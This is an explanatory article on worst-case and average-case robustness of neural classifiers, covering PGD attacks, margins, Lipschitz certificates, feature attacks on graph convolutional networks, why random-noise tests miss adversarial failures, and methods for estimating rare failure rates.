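# Worst-case and average-case robustness of neural classifiers, and bounds on expected robustness for graph neural networks under feature attacks

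## Worst-case and average-case robustness, and what a graph neural network computes

A classifier is a function that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a photograph "cat" or "truck", or a scientific paper by its field. A neural classifier computes a score for every class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest one. Robustness is the degree to which that prediction stays the same when the input changes a little. The change may come from a noisy sensor or from somebody who wants the classifier to fail, and a network can be robust to the first kind of change but not the second. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an ordinarily trained network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 94.85% of the test images correctly. On those images, its prediction stayed the same under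 small random noise 97.64% of the time, but its accuracy was zero under a deliberate search for harmful changes.

### Perturbations, budgets and attacks

An input is a vector x of d numbers, its features. F(x) is the vector of logits and f(x) is the predicted class. A perturbation δ is a vector of d numbers added to x. Its size depends on the norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature, and the ℓ₂ norm is the ordinary Euclidean length. The two can differ greatly in high dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 features, so a perturbation that moves every one of them by 0.03 has ℓ∞ size 0.03 and ℓ₂ size 0.03 × √3,072, about 1.66. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size under consideration, so it is meaningful only for a specified norm.

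In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started any robustness claim by fixing the set of allowed perturbations, then asked what happens within that set. For images, they used an ℓ∞ ball to approximate changes that people would not notice, and left better notions of visual similarity to later work.

An attack is a procedure that searches the budget for a perturbation that makes the classifier fail. An attacker who knows the network's weights can compute the gradient of the loss (the penalty for a wrong answer) with respect to the input. The gradient shows which way to move each feature to make the answer worse. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε along the signs of the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each, pulls the point back inside the budget:

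xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ loss(xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, y is the true class, and Π is the projection onto the ball of radius ε around the original input. The attack increases the loss, so "descent" refers to descent on the negative loss. PGD usually runs from several random starting points, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as the standard benchmark attack.

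PGD is a search, so it can miss the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better. They also acknowledged that isolated, much worse perturbations might exist that PGD does not find. Accuracy under PGD is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget.

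### The worst case, the average case and the margin

A prediction is worst-case robust at budget ε if no perturbation within the budget changes it:

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Average-case robustness replaces "every" with a probability. Somebody must first choose a distribution of perturbations, for instance uniform noise inside the ball, or Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each feature. The measure is then

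p(x) = P[ f(x + δ) = f(x) ], with δ drawn from that distribution.

A point either is or isn't worst-case robust, whereas average-case robustness is a number between 0 and 1. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, illustrate the difference with two points. The model correctly classifies 99% of the neighbourhood around point A but only 1% of that around point B. Neither point is worst-case robust, even though a random perturbation rarely causes a misclassification at A and almost always does at B. Han et al. consider the worst-case measure right for security and the average-case measure better suited to understanding and debugging a model.

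If the noise always stays within the budget, worst-case robustness implies p(x) = 1, so a value below 1 proves that a harmful perturbation exists. The converse almost holds, since p(x) = 1 allows harmful perturbations only in a set that random draws hit with probability zero. Gaussian noise weakens the link further because its length is unbounded. In high dimensions that length concentrates near σ√d, as Han and colleagues note, so σ = 0.03 on a CIFAR-10 image produces perturbations of ℓ₂ length close to 1.66. An average-case result at this σ and a worst-case result for an ℓ₂ budget of 0.5 therefore describe different regions of input space.

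Probabilistic robustness lies between the two definitions. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) fix a small tolerance ρ and require that random perturbations cause an error with probability at most ρ. Their premise is that a few rare perturbations cause most of the drawbacks of requiring worst-case robustness. Zhang and colleagues instead use "probabilistic robustness" to mean the probability itself, with no threshold.

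Robustness measures also differ in what they count as a failure. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, distinguish a changed prediction, f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), from a wrong one, f(x + δ) ≠ y. A network that returns the same class for every input never changes its prediction, so it is perfectly robust by the first criterion but useless as a classifier. Robust accuracy avoids this problem because it counts only correct predictions.

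The margin turns the worst case into a distance:

r(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) }

The robustness radius r(x) is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction at x, so a prediction is worst-case robust at budget ε exactly when r(x) > ε. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines it this way for two classes, regardless of the true label. *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier* (Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues, 2020) calls it the radius of robustness and sets it to zero wherever the classifier is already wrong.

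Both measures are easy to compute for a linear classifier. Take two features and the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, whose sign gives the class. At x = (2, 1) the score is 5 and the weight vector (3, 4) has length 5, so the distance to the boundary is r = 5/5 = 1. The nearest boundary point is (1.4, 0.2). Under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each feature, the prediction stays the same with probability Φ(r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For σ = 0.5 this is Φ(2), about 0.977. An attacker with a budget of 1.2 can therefore change this prediction, even though nearly 98% of noise draws do not. The contrast between the two measures is mild with only two features, but Fawzi and colleagues show that for linear classifiers it grows in proportion to √d, where d is the number of features.

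### Averaging over perturbations and averaging over inputs

So far everything concerns one input. A single figure for a whole model needs another average, this time over the data, and this is where the terms get tangled. The two losses that Robey and colleagues set side by side make the structure visible:

worst case: average over inputs (x, y) of [ maximum over δ of loss(x + δ, y) ]

average case: average over inputs (x, y) of [ average over δ of loss(x + δ, y) ]

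Both lines begin with an average over inputs. Only the operation inside the brackets decides whether the measure concerns an attacker or noise.

An average margin is the mean of r(x) over a set of inputs. It belongs with the first line because each term in the mean is the distance to the nearest failure, and it does not involve random noise. Yet Giraudon and colleagues call this quantity "mean-case robustness" and reserve "worst-case robustness" for the smallest margin in the dataset. Han and colleagues use a nearly identical name for a largely unrelated quantity. Fawzi and colleagues also note that for support vector machines, an older family of classifiers, "margin" traditionally means the minimum distance to the boundary over all training points, not the average.

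| Perturbation | Inputs | Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst within the budget | One | Margin r(x), compared with ε | Can an attacker change this prediction? |
| Random | One | Average-case robustness p(x) | How often does noise change this prediction? |
| Worst within the budget | Many | Robust accuracy | On what share of inputs does the model stay correct whatever the attacker does? |
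| Worst, with no fixed budget | Many | Average margin | Which of two models keeps its boundary farther from the data on average? |
| Random | Many | Mean of p(x) | How often does noise change predictions across the data? |

Researchers use the fourth row to rank models. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) reviewed 13 papers on one family of defences. Most of those papers reported an average of this type, with a proven lower bound in place of each margin.

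Which row matters depends on where the perturbations come from. Wang and colleagues describe a network that diagnoses disease from medical images, where scanners differ between hospitals and add random noise. One network might resist every perturbation on 80% of patients but often fail under ordinary noise on the other 20%. Another might withstand 95% of random perturbations overall, though few of its predictions are worst-case robust. The second network is better for this hospital, even though its robust accuracy is lower. If an attacker chose the perturbations instead, the first would be better.

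### Lipschitz constants and certificates

An attack that succeeds gives an upper bound on the margin: this perturbation works, and a smaller one may exist. A certificate bounds the margin from the other side. It is a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget changes a given prediction. The simplest certificates rest on the Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input:

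‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖₂ for all x and x′

For the function F(x) = 3x, the constant is 3, so changing the input by 0.1 changes the output by 0.3.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, combine the Lipschitz constant L with the logit gap, the amount by which the true class's logit exceeds the next highest. No perturbation of ℓ₂ size below gap/(√2 · L) can change a correct prediction. The √2 is needed because one logit can fall while another rises, so when the output vector moves by a length s, the difference between two of its entries changes by at most √2 · s. For a gap of 2, this certified radius is about 1.41 when L = 1 and 0.07 when L = 20.

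Tsuzuku and colleagues call the gap a "prediction margin", which can be confusing because the gap is a difference between scores, while r(x) is a distance in input space. A large gap does not imply a large r(x). *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with built-in Lipschitz limits, points out that an ordinary network can have a much larger gap at an input than a 1-Lipschitz network and lose it over a far shorter distance. High confidence in a prediction is therefore not evidence of robustness unless L is known and small.

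Computing L exactly for a neural network is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes, so practitioners bound it from above by multiplying the constants of the layers. If the first layer magnifies changes by at most 2 and the second by at most 3, the pair magnifies them by at most 6. The product is a valid bound but often a very loose one, because the change that one layer magnifies most may not be one that the next layer magnifies most. For an ordinarily trained network, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that their layer-by-layer bound was about 40 times the actual constant, which shrinks the certified radius by the same factor. A small certified radius can therefore result from either a fragile prediction or a loose bound.

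### Classifying the nodes of a graph

A graph neural network takes connections between objects as part of its input. The usual test bed is a citation network. Cora, one of the datasets used in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016), has 2,708 scientific papers as nodes and 5,429 citation links as edges. Each paper has 1,433 features, a "bag of words" that records which words from a fixed vocabulary the paper uses but not their order. The network must sort the papers into seven classes, given the labels of only 20 papers per class. Citations help because they carry information that a paper's own words may lack.

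For n nodes with d features each, the features form a matrix X with n rows and d columns, and the links form an n × n adjacency matrix A with a 1 wherever two papers are connected. Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN) repeats one operation:

h′ = φ(Â h W)

The matrix h holds the current numbers for every node, one row per node, and in the first layer h = X. Multiplying by the learned weight matrix W combines the numbers within each row, using the same weights for every node. Multiplying by Â replaces each row with a weighted sum of that node's row and its neighbours' rows. The function φ then acts on each number separately; a common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. Kipf and Welling's standard model has two such layers, and the second ends in a softmax, which converts each node's logits into probabilities.

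We build Â by adding a link from every node to itself (a self-loop), so that each node keeps part of its own information. We then divide the entry for nodes i and j by √(cᵢcⱼ), where cᵢ is the number of neighbours of node i plus one. Kipf and Welling introduced this normalisation because their initial operator could make numbers explode or vanish over many layers.

Each layer carries information one step along the edges, so a two-layer GCN draws on everything within two steps of a node. A chain of three papers shows what that means for robustness. Paper 1 is linked to paper 2 and paper 2 to paper 3, with no link between 1 and 3. Counting self-loops, c = 2, 3 and 2, which gives

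Â = [ 0.500 0.408 0 ; 0.408 0.333 0.408 ; 0 0.408 0.500 ]

with semicolons between the rows. Let each paper have one positive feature and let every weight be 1, so that ReLU changes nothing. Now raise the feature of paper 1 by 1 and leave the other two alone.

| Node | Change to its feature | Change after one layer | Change after two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.417 |
| Paper 2 | 0 | 0.408 | 0.340 |
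| Paper 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.167 |

Paper 3's output moves by a sixth of the original change, although its own features stay the same and it has no direct link to paper 1. Larger learned weights and shorter paths increase the effect. With a weight of 2 in each layer, every entry in the last column is four times as large, and paper 3's output moves by 0.667.

The result also depends on the self-loops. Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, write the layer with a normalised adjacency matrix whose formula shows no self-loops. If that formula is taken literally on this chain, with weights of 1, paper 3 would move by 0.5 instead of 0.167.

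### Feature attacks

The change to paper 1 is a small example of a feature attack, which alters the numbers attached to nodes but leaves the graph's edges alone. Abbahaddou and colleagues measure the distance between two graphs as a weighted sum of the change in A and the change in X, after matching up the nodes. A feature attack puts all the weight on X, and its budget is ‖X − X̃‖ < ε, where X̃ is the altered features. Other attacks change the edges, or both the edges and the features. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, cites an attack that flips the prediction for a chosen node with very few changes to the edges and features around it, but cautions that real adversaries may not be free to rewrite arbitrary edges. Features are often easier to change, since an author controls the words of a paper but not who cites it. The norm ball is still an idealisation,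 because most small real-valued changes to a bag of words don't correspond to any possible edit of a text.

*Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025) tests average-case robustness by adding random Gaussian noise to the node features of citation networks, whereas a search over X̃ tests worst-case robustness.

In either case, failure is harder to define for a graph, because one perturbed input yields n predictions, and some may change while others stay the same. Abbahaddou and colleagues therefore set a threshold τ on how far the output as a whole may move. They define expected vulnerability as the probability, over both input graphs and random perturbations within the budget, that the output moves by more than τ.

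## Why random noise says little about the worst perturbation

With many features, random noise generally has to be much larger than an attack to change a prediction, so a probability over random perturbations, such as expected vulnerability, is a poor guide to security. A linear classifier shows why noise has to be larger.

### The gap for a linear classifier

A linear classifier assigns a class by the sign of the score w·x + b. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, so only the part of δ along w has any effect. An attacker puts all of δ along w and needs a length of exactly r, the margin, to reach the decision boundary.

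Random noise of length ε spreads over all d directions. Its squared length ε² is the sum of d squared components, and since no direction is special, each has the same average, ε²/d. If we turn the axes so that one of them lies along w, the typical movement towards or away from the boundary is only ε/√d. For large d this component is close to normally distributed, so

P[noise of length ε changes the prediction] ≈ 1 − Φ(r√d/ε)

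This is the earlier formula for two features, with σ = ε/√d.

For an input with 1,433 features, as in Cora, a margin of 1 and noise of length 10, the component of the noise along w has a standard deviation of 10/√1,433, or about 0.26. The noise crosses the boundary only if this component exceeds 1, which is 3.79 standard deviations and happens about 8 times in 100,000. An attacker can reach the boundary with a perturbation of length 1, a tenth of the noise length. A tester who tried 1,000 random perturbations of length 10 would have only about a 7% chance of seeing any failure.

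The number of features does most of the work here. The attacker needs a length of 1 in every row of this table:

| Features d | How often noise of length 10 crosses a flat boundary at distance 1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 47 in 100 |
| 100 | 16 in 100 |
| 1,433 (a Cora paper) | 8 in 100,000 |
| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 image) | 1.5 in 100 million |

Fawzi and colleagues (2015) proved a general version. For each input, they take the largest radius at which random perturbations of that length change the prediction with probability at most ρ. They average this radius over the data and divide the result by the average margin. For a linear classifier and any ρ below 1/12, the ratio lies between √d/√(2 ln(2/ρ)) and √d/√(1 − 12ρ). At ρ = 0.01, these bounds are 0.31√d and 1.07√d, or about 12 and 40 for d = 1,433. The normal approximation gives 16, which is within the bounds.

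They also measured the ratio for support vector machines trained to tell handwritten 4s from 5s in the MNIST dataset, with every image scaled to length 1. For the linear machine, the smallest perturbation they could find that changed the prediction had an average length of 0.08. Random noise had to reach a length of 0.97, nearly that of the image, before it changed more than 1% of predictions. The ratio of 12 is within the theorem's range of 9 to 30 for images with 784 pixels. Machines with quadratic and cubic boundaries, which the theorem doesn't cover, had ratios of 11 and 10.

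### Noise confined to a subspace

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) define a semi-random regime, in which an attacker picks the worst perturbation within a randomly chosen subspace of m dimensions.

For a linear classifier, the attacker can now use only the part of w that lies in the subspace. On average, m of the d directions hold a share m/d of a vector's squared length, so this part is about √(m/d) times as long as w. The attacker has to compensate with a longer perturbation, of length about

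r · √(d/m)

This length equals the margin r when m = d, and the r√d of pure noise when m = 1. In the Cora-sized example, an attacker who controls 25 random directions, under 2% of the total, typically needs a length of about 7.6. Pure noise almost always fails even at length 10, so a little control helps the attacker a lot. If m is 1% of d, the attacker needs 10 times the margin, however large d is. Pure noise needs nearly 400 times the margin for an ImageNet photograph with about 150,000 features.

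The formula describes typical cases. The 2016 paper gives bounds that multiply it by constants, which are close to 1 once m reaches about 250. The bounds are much looser for m = 1, because a single random direction may run almost parallel to the boundary.

Neural networks have curved decision boundaries, so the argument also needs a condition on curvature. At each boundary point, Fawzi and colleagues fit the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays on one side of it. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the radius of the smallest of these balls. It is 0 for a flat boundary and 1/R for a sphere of radius R.

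Curvature matters because a random perturbation travels far parallel to the boundary before it gets near it. Over a parallel distance s, the boundary bends by roughly κs²/2. For s = r√(d/m), the bend is κr²d/(2m), which is small compared with r only if κr is small compared with m/d. The theorem therefore requires κr to be at most 0.2 · m/d, divided by a constant that is near 1 for large m. Under that condition, the √(d/m) law still holds, with somewhat looser constants.

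This condition is much stricter when m, the dimension of the subspace, is small. With 1,433 features, the boundary's radius of curvature must be more than 50 times the margin if the subspace has a tenth of the dimensions, and more than 7,000 times the margin for a single random direction.

Experiments testing the law measured the ratio of the smallest perturbation inside a random subspace to the smallest unrestricted one, then divided it by √(d/m). A perfect fit gives 1. The experiments used a small network, LeNet, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and two larger VGG networks on ImageNet, with 1,000 samples per network and subspaces ranging from the full space down to a hundredth of its dimension. The averages all fell between 1.00 and 1.10. Individual results varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.34 for LeNet on MNIST in the smallest subspaces.

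This is good but indirect evidence that the boundaries are nearly flat at the relevant scale. Because κ is hard to estimate in high dimensions, they plotted two-dimensional slices instead, which showed little bending except where the boundaries of different classes meet. The averages also stop at m = d/100, and the case of pure noise requires a much flatter boundary than m = d/100 does.

### Accurate classifiers that only seem stable

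Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, turn the gap into a warning about testing. For noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius ε, and a flat boundary at distance r, they prove that

P[noise changes the prediction] ≤ ½ (1 − r²/ε²)^(d/2)

The bound shrinks exponentially as d grows. In the Cora-sized example it is 37 in 100,000, about five times the actual probability.

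They then show that a whole dataset can be in this position. In their simplest model, each of two classes occupies a ball of radius 1, the centres are 2s apart, and a flat boundary runs halfway between them. In high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any plane through its centre, so most points are about s from the boundary. For s = 0.1, 3,072 features and points spread evenly through each ball, their bounds imply that the classifier errs on at most 1 point in 10 million. An attack of length 0.2 succeeds on all but about 1 in 10 million, while random noise from a ball of radius 0.2 causes an error at most about 2 times in 100,000.

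The gradient points straight at the boundary in this model, so the attack is also easy to find. A perturbation that pushes one point well across the boundary will probably push other points of the same class across it too. Sutton and colleagues extend the analysis to other data distributions and to moderately curved boundaries.

In the experiments, they split three image collections into two-class problems and trained a separate network on each problem. For every correctly classified image, they computed one gradient and looked for the shortest step along it that changed the prediction. When this attack worked, they sampled 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was a fixed multiple of the attack's length. They also tested two pre-trained networks on ImageNet. The noise columns show the share of attackable images for which at least one random perturbation changed the prediction.

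| Test images | Attack succeeds | Noise, 2 × attack | Noise, 5 × attack | Noise, 10 × attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | not measured | not measured | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.07% | not measured | not measured | 1.4% |

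The first three rows are medians over several two-class problems.

The direction of the effect is clear, but the flat-boundary formula fits these numbers badly. At ten times the attack's length on CIFAR-10, the bound allows about 1 success in 10 million draws, so at least one of 2,000 draws should have succeeded on at most 0.02% of images, but the observed rate was 40%. One likely reason is that searching along a single gradient overstates the margin. If the true margins were about 0.6 times the attack's length, a flat boundary would produce roughly the observed rate. Curved boundaries could also contribute.

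In a second model, two half-balls face each other across a gap. If the gap closes completely, the failure rate under noise no longer falls to zero as d grows, because typical points lie within about 1/√d of the boundary and noise of a fixed length moves them toward or away from it by a similar amount. The ratio r√d/ε therefore stays roughly constant. Sutton and colleagues conclude that the margin hides the vulnerability, because even a small margin that doesn't shrink with d keeps noise from reaching the boundary, but an attacker can still reach it.

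### Whether the gap explains fragility

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* that the gap between average-case and worst-case robustness can't explain why neural networks in particular are fragile, because almost every classifier has such a gap, including theoretically optimal ones. They think a network's worst-case robustness should instead be compared with that of the best possible classifier.

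Their basic example has d classes with one training point each. Each point has d coordinates, all independent standard normal numbers, so two points are about √(2d) apart. A classifier that picks the nearest training point therefore withstands any perturbation up to about half that distance, √(d/2), which is about 27 for d = 1,433. They compare it with a network that outputs 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others at each training point. A perturbation of constant size is enough to change this network's prediction, however large d is.

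| Classifier | Random noise it tolerates | Worst-case perturbation it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest training point | Of order d | Of order √d |
| Network | Of order √d | Constant |

Both rows have the same √d gap, but the second classifier is far more fragile.

Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call feature compression. The optimal classifier separates two points along the line that joins them. The network's score may change fastest in a direction at an angle θ to that line. An attacker who moves in that direction needs only about |cos θ| times the distance that the optimal classifier would require, if the gradient has a similar size along both routes. In high dimensions, θ can easily be close to 90 degrees.

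Their experiments support this mechanism on a small scale. They built datasets for which they could calculate the optimal classifier and trained linear networks with 12 input features. In the 18 runs that matched the theory's assumptions, the networks withstood on average 0.36 of the perturbation that the optimal classifier could, and the theory predicted 0.33. In non-linear networks with 17 features, an attack needed about 15% of the optimal distance, and |cos θ| was also about 0.15. With so few features, these tests are better evidence about the role of the angle than about growth with √d. The optimal classifier for MNIST is unknown, so they made a substitute by erasing part of a 7 until the network classified it as a 1.

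The theorem is weaker as a claim about neural networks in general. Its proof treats the network as linear, and the extension to non-linear networks is local and models the gradients as random vectors. The nearest-point rule is also linear, because comparing the distances ‖x − xᵢ‖² is equivalent to comparing the scores xᵢ·x − ‖xᵢ‖²/2, so a linear network with suitable weights and biases could have the larger margin. The fragility in this example comes from requiring outputs of exactly 1 and 0, which Gao and colleagues justify partly by the agreement with trained networks.

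Their logical point still holds, and the 2015 paper by Fawzi and colleagues gives a simpler example of it. In this example, images of 2 × 2 pixels show either a vertical or a horizontal line. Every pixel is 0.05 brighter in the vertical images and 0.05 darker in the horizontal ones. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly by total brightness, but its margin is at most 0.1. A quadratic classifier that uses the line's orientation also separates them perfectly, with a margin of about 0.71. With only four features, the √d factor has little to do with this difference.

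The √d law predicts how much random noise it takes to cross a given margin, which explains why noise tests miss fragile predictions. It doesn't explain why the margin is small, which the feature-compression argument addresses. The two-ball model doesn't explain this either, because it assumes that the classes are close together, and for evenly spread points its boundary is already the most accurate one possible. Real networks seem to have much smaller margins than the data allow. In the MNIST test above, the linear machine's average margin was 0.08, while the average distance from an image to the nearest one of the other digit was 0.72.

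### Two classifiers that the measures rank in opposite orders

If the decision boundary is flat, the gap between worst-case and average-case robustness is predictable. For a fixed d and ε, a larger margin always means fewer failures under noise, so both measures rank classifiers in the same order. The failure rate also gives a lower bound on the margin. For an input with 1,433 features, if noise of length 10 changes the prediction less than 1% of the time, a flat boundary must be at least 0.61 away. The shared ranking and the lower bound may not hold if the boundary is curved.

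A change in training can improve a network's average-case robustness while reducing its worst-case robustness. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, added a term to the training loss that controls class selectivity, the degree to which a unit responds to one class more than to others. Lowering selectivity raised the accuracy of ResNet18, a standard image network, on corrupted images from 13.5% to 17%, but reduced its accuracy under fast gradient sign method and PGD attacks. Their average case uses naturalistic image corruptions, which are not the same as random noise, so it is only a loose counterpart to the probability p(x).

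A constructed example shows the reversal exactly. Both classifiers below have 1,433 input features and give the correct class at the point x.

- The first has a flat boundary at distance 1 from x.
- The second gives the correct class everywhere except in a pocket, a ball of radius 0.05 whose nearest point is 0.1 from x.

| | Flat boundary | Pocket |
|---|---|---|
| Margin at x | 1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that noise from a ball of radius 10 changes the prediction | About 8 in 100,000 | About 1 in 10³²⁹⁷ |

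The pocket's probability is the ratio of two volumes, (0.05/10)¹⁴³³. No feasible amount of sampling would find it. The second classifier has better average-case robustness, but its margin is one tenth as large. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can change its prediction but not the first classifier's.

The √d law fails here because the pocket is too sharply curved. Its curvature is 1/0.05 = 20, so κr is 2, but the theorem for a single random direction requires κr to be less than 0.00014. If we applied the law anyway, we would expect noise of length about 4 to change the prediction often.

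The reversal also depends on noise that exceeds the attacker's budget and is large enough to cross the flat boundary. If the noise comes from a ball of radius 0.5, it cannot reach that boundary and the first classifier never fails. The first classifier is then more robust on both measures, though the difference in average robustness is too small to measure.

Pockets can occur in trained classifiers. In their MNIST study, Fawzi and colleagues left one type of support vector machine out of the noise measurements because it often assigned one class only "small pockets" of the input space, which could make the noise radius infinite for inputs of the other class.

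## Estimating robustness over perturbations and training for it

The simplest way to estimate average-case robustness is to run the classifier on N random perturbations of the input and divide the number of failures, k, by N. This estimate of the failure rate works well when failures are common. The √d gap tends to make them rare, and the main obstacle is then the number of perturbations needed.

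### How many draws a test needs

If N draws produce no failures, the true failure rate may still be above zero, with a 95% upper limit of about 3/N. This is because, at a true rate of v, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − v)ᴺ, which is about e^(−Nv) and drops to 5% once Nv reaches 3.

| Draws, with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
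| 3 million | 1 in a million |

Measuring a failure rate takes more draws than bounding it. Measuring it to a relative error of about 10% requires roughly 100 failures, which means about 100 million draws if the rate is one in a million.

This calculation doesn't depend on the number of features. Han and colleagues note that the estimate's error shrinks as 1/√N in any dimension, but they still needed about 10,000 draws per image before their estimates settled. For 50 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet18, this took 20 minutes on a GPU. At that speed, three million draws would take about two hours for a single image.

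Estimating an average over a whole dataset takes much less computation. Wang and colleagues found that one random perturbation per input is often accurate enough for both testing and training. The errors on individual inputs cancel out, and a small group of fragile inputs contributes most of the average. If 10% of 10,000 test images fail under one draw each, the standard error is only 0.3 percentage points, but one draw gives almost no information about any particular image. The same arithmetic applies to sampled estimates of a graph model's expected vulnerability.

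### Estimates from a linearised network

Estimating the robustness of a two-class linear classifier requires no sampling, because its prediction stays the same under Gaussian noise with probability Φ(r/σ). Han and colleagues extend this formula to many classes and then to neural networks.

With C classes, the predicted class t shares a boundary with each of the C − 1 others. Let gᵢ be the logit of class t minus the logit of class i. Since gᵢ is zero on the boundary between the two classes, the distance to that boundary for a linear classifier is gᵢ(x)/‖∇gᵢ‖. The prediction stays the same if the noise crosses none of the boundaries. Adding the probabilities of crossing each boundary would overestimate the probability that the prediction changes, because a single perturbation can cross several.

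Suppose two boundaries are each at distance 1 and σ = 0.5, so the noise crosses each of them 2.3% of the time. The prediction then stays the same 95.5% of the time if the boundaries are perpendicular and 97.7% if they coincide. Han and colleagues account for the angles with the cumulative distribution function of a (C − 1)-dimensional normal variable, whose correlations are the cosines of the angles between the gradients of the gᵢ. Software still evaluates this function by sampling, but for CIFAR-10 it samples in 9 dimensions instead of 3,072.

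For a neural network, they replace each gᵢ with a linear approximation. The Taylor estimator takes the value and gradient at x itself. The MMSE (minimum mean squared error) estimator averages both over several noisy copies of x, so that the approximation fits the whole neighbourhood better. These are the times for the same 50 images:

| Estimator | Noisy copies per image | Time on a graphics processor |
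|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 10,000 | 19 min 56 s |
| MMSE | 5 | 6 s |
| Taylor | None | 2 s |

The timings in Han and colleagues' table imply speed-ups of about 200 and 600 times, but their text reports 17 and 35 times. The analytical estimators are much faster by either count.

In their accuracy tests, which used 500 noisy copies for the MMSE estimator, both methods agreed well with plain sampling at small σ and less well as σ grew. The MMSE estimator was slightly better. The error also increases when the boundary is more curved. Networks trained with a penalty on large gradients are closer to linear, so their estimates stay accurate at larger σ. The softmax confidence was a poor substitute, as expected, since it doesn't depend on σ.

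These tests support the estimators only where failures are fairly common. The reference values came from 10,000 draws, too few to measure failure rates much below 3 in 10,000. A linear approximation would also miss a small region of errors away from x unless that region affected the gradients near x. The estimators are better suited to ranking many inputs. Han and colleagues used them to show that a CIFAR-10 network was much more robust on frogs than on aeroplanes, and that the most fragile images often show an object similar in colour to its background.

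### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate tiny failure rates by breaking one rare event into a chain of common ones. They give every perturbed input a score s, the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the original class. The prediction has changed once s reaches zero. Their method, adaptive multi-level splitting, then works as follows:

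1. Draw N perturbations and compute the score of each.
2. Set a level that only the top tenth reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are N perturbations again.
4. Move each copy by a series of small random steps, rejecting steps that leave the budget or fall below the level.
5. Return to step 2 with the new scores, and stop when the level reaches zero.

The estimated failure rate is the product of the surviving shares. Six rounds that each keep a tenth give one in a million.

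The number of network evaluations grows with the number of rounds, so it rises with the logarithm of one over the rate being estimated. In the main experiments, N was 10,000 and each copy took 1,000 steps, which comes to about 10 million evaluations per round. Estimating a rate of one in a million then takes about 60 million evaluations, not much less than the 100 million draws that plain sampling needs for a 10% error. A rate of 1 in 10²⁰ takes about 200 million evaluations, whereas plain sampling would need 10²².

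If no failure exists, the scores never reach zero, so the procedure would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it and report zero when the running estimate falls below a chosen threshold. Any positive estimate comes with a failing input, but a reported zero does not prove worst-case robustness.

They tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network has only six inputs, so formal verification could determine which of the 500 test properties had counterexamples, and 172 did. Splitting found a counterexample for each of the 172, typically in about 3 seconds per property. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws took about 3 minutes and missed the 8 rarest.

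On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the estimates agreed with plain sampling wherever plain sampling was feasible. CIFAR-10 needed more random steps per round than MNIST because it has about four times as many features. There is no independent check on the estimates for much rarer failures in these larger networks. The copies move towards higher scores, so they could miss a failure region that no path of rising scores leads to.

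Importance sampling, an older approach, draws samples from a distribution shifted towards the failures and reweights them to correct for the shift. It requires knowing where the failures are. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) describes a search for "dominating points", the most probable failures in each part of the failure region, for an MNIST network with only two layers of 20 neurons. After a week, the search had found 100 of these points and was still unfinished.

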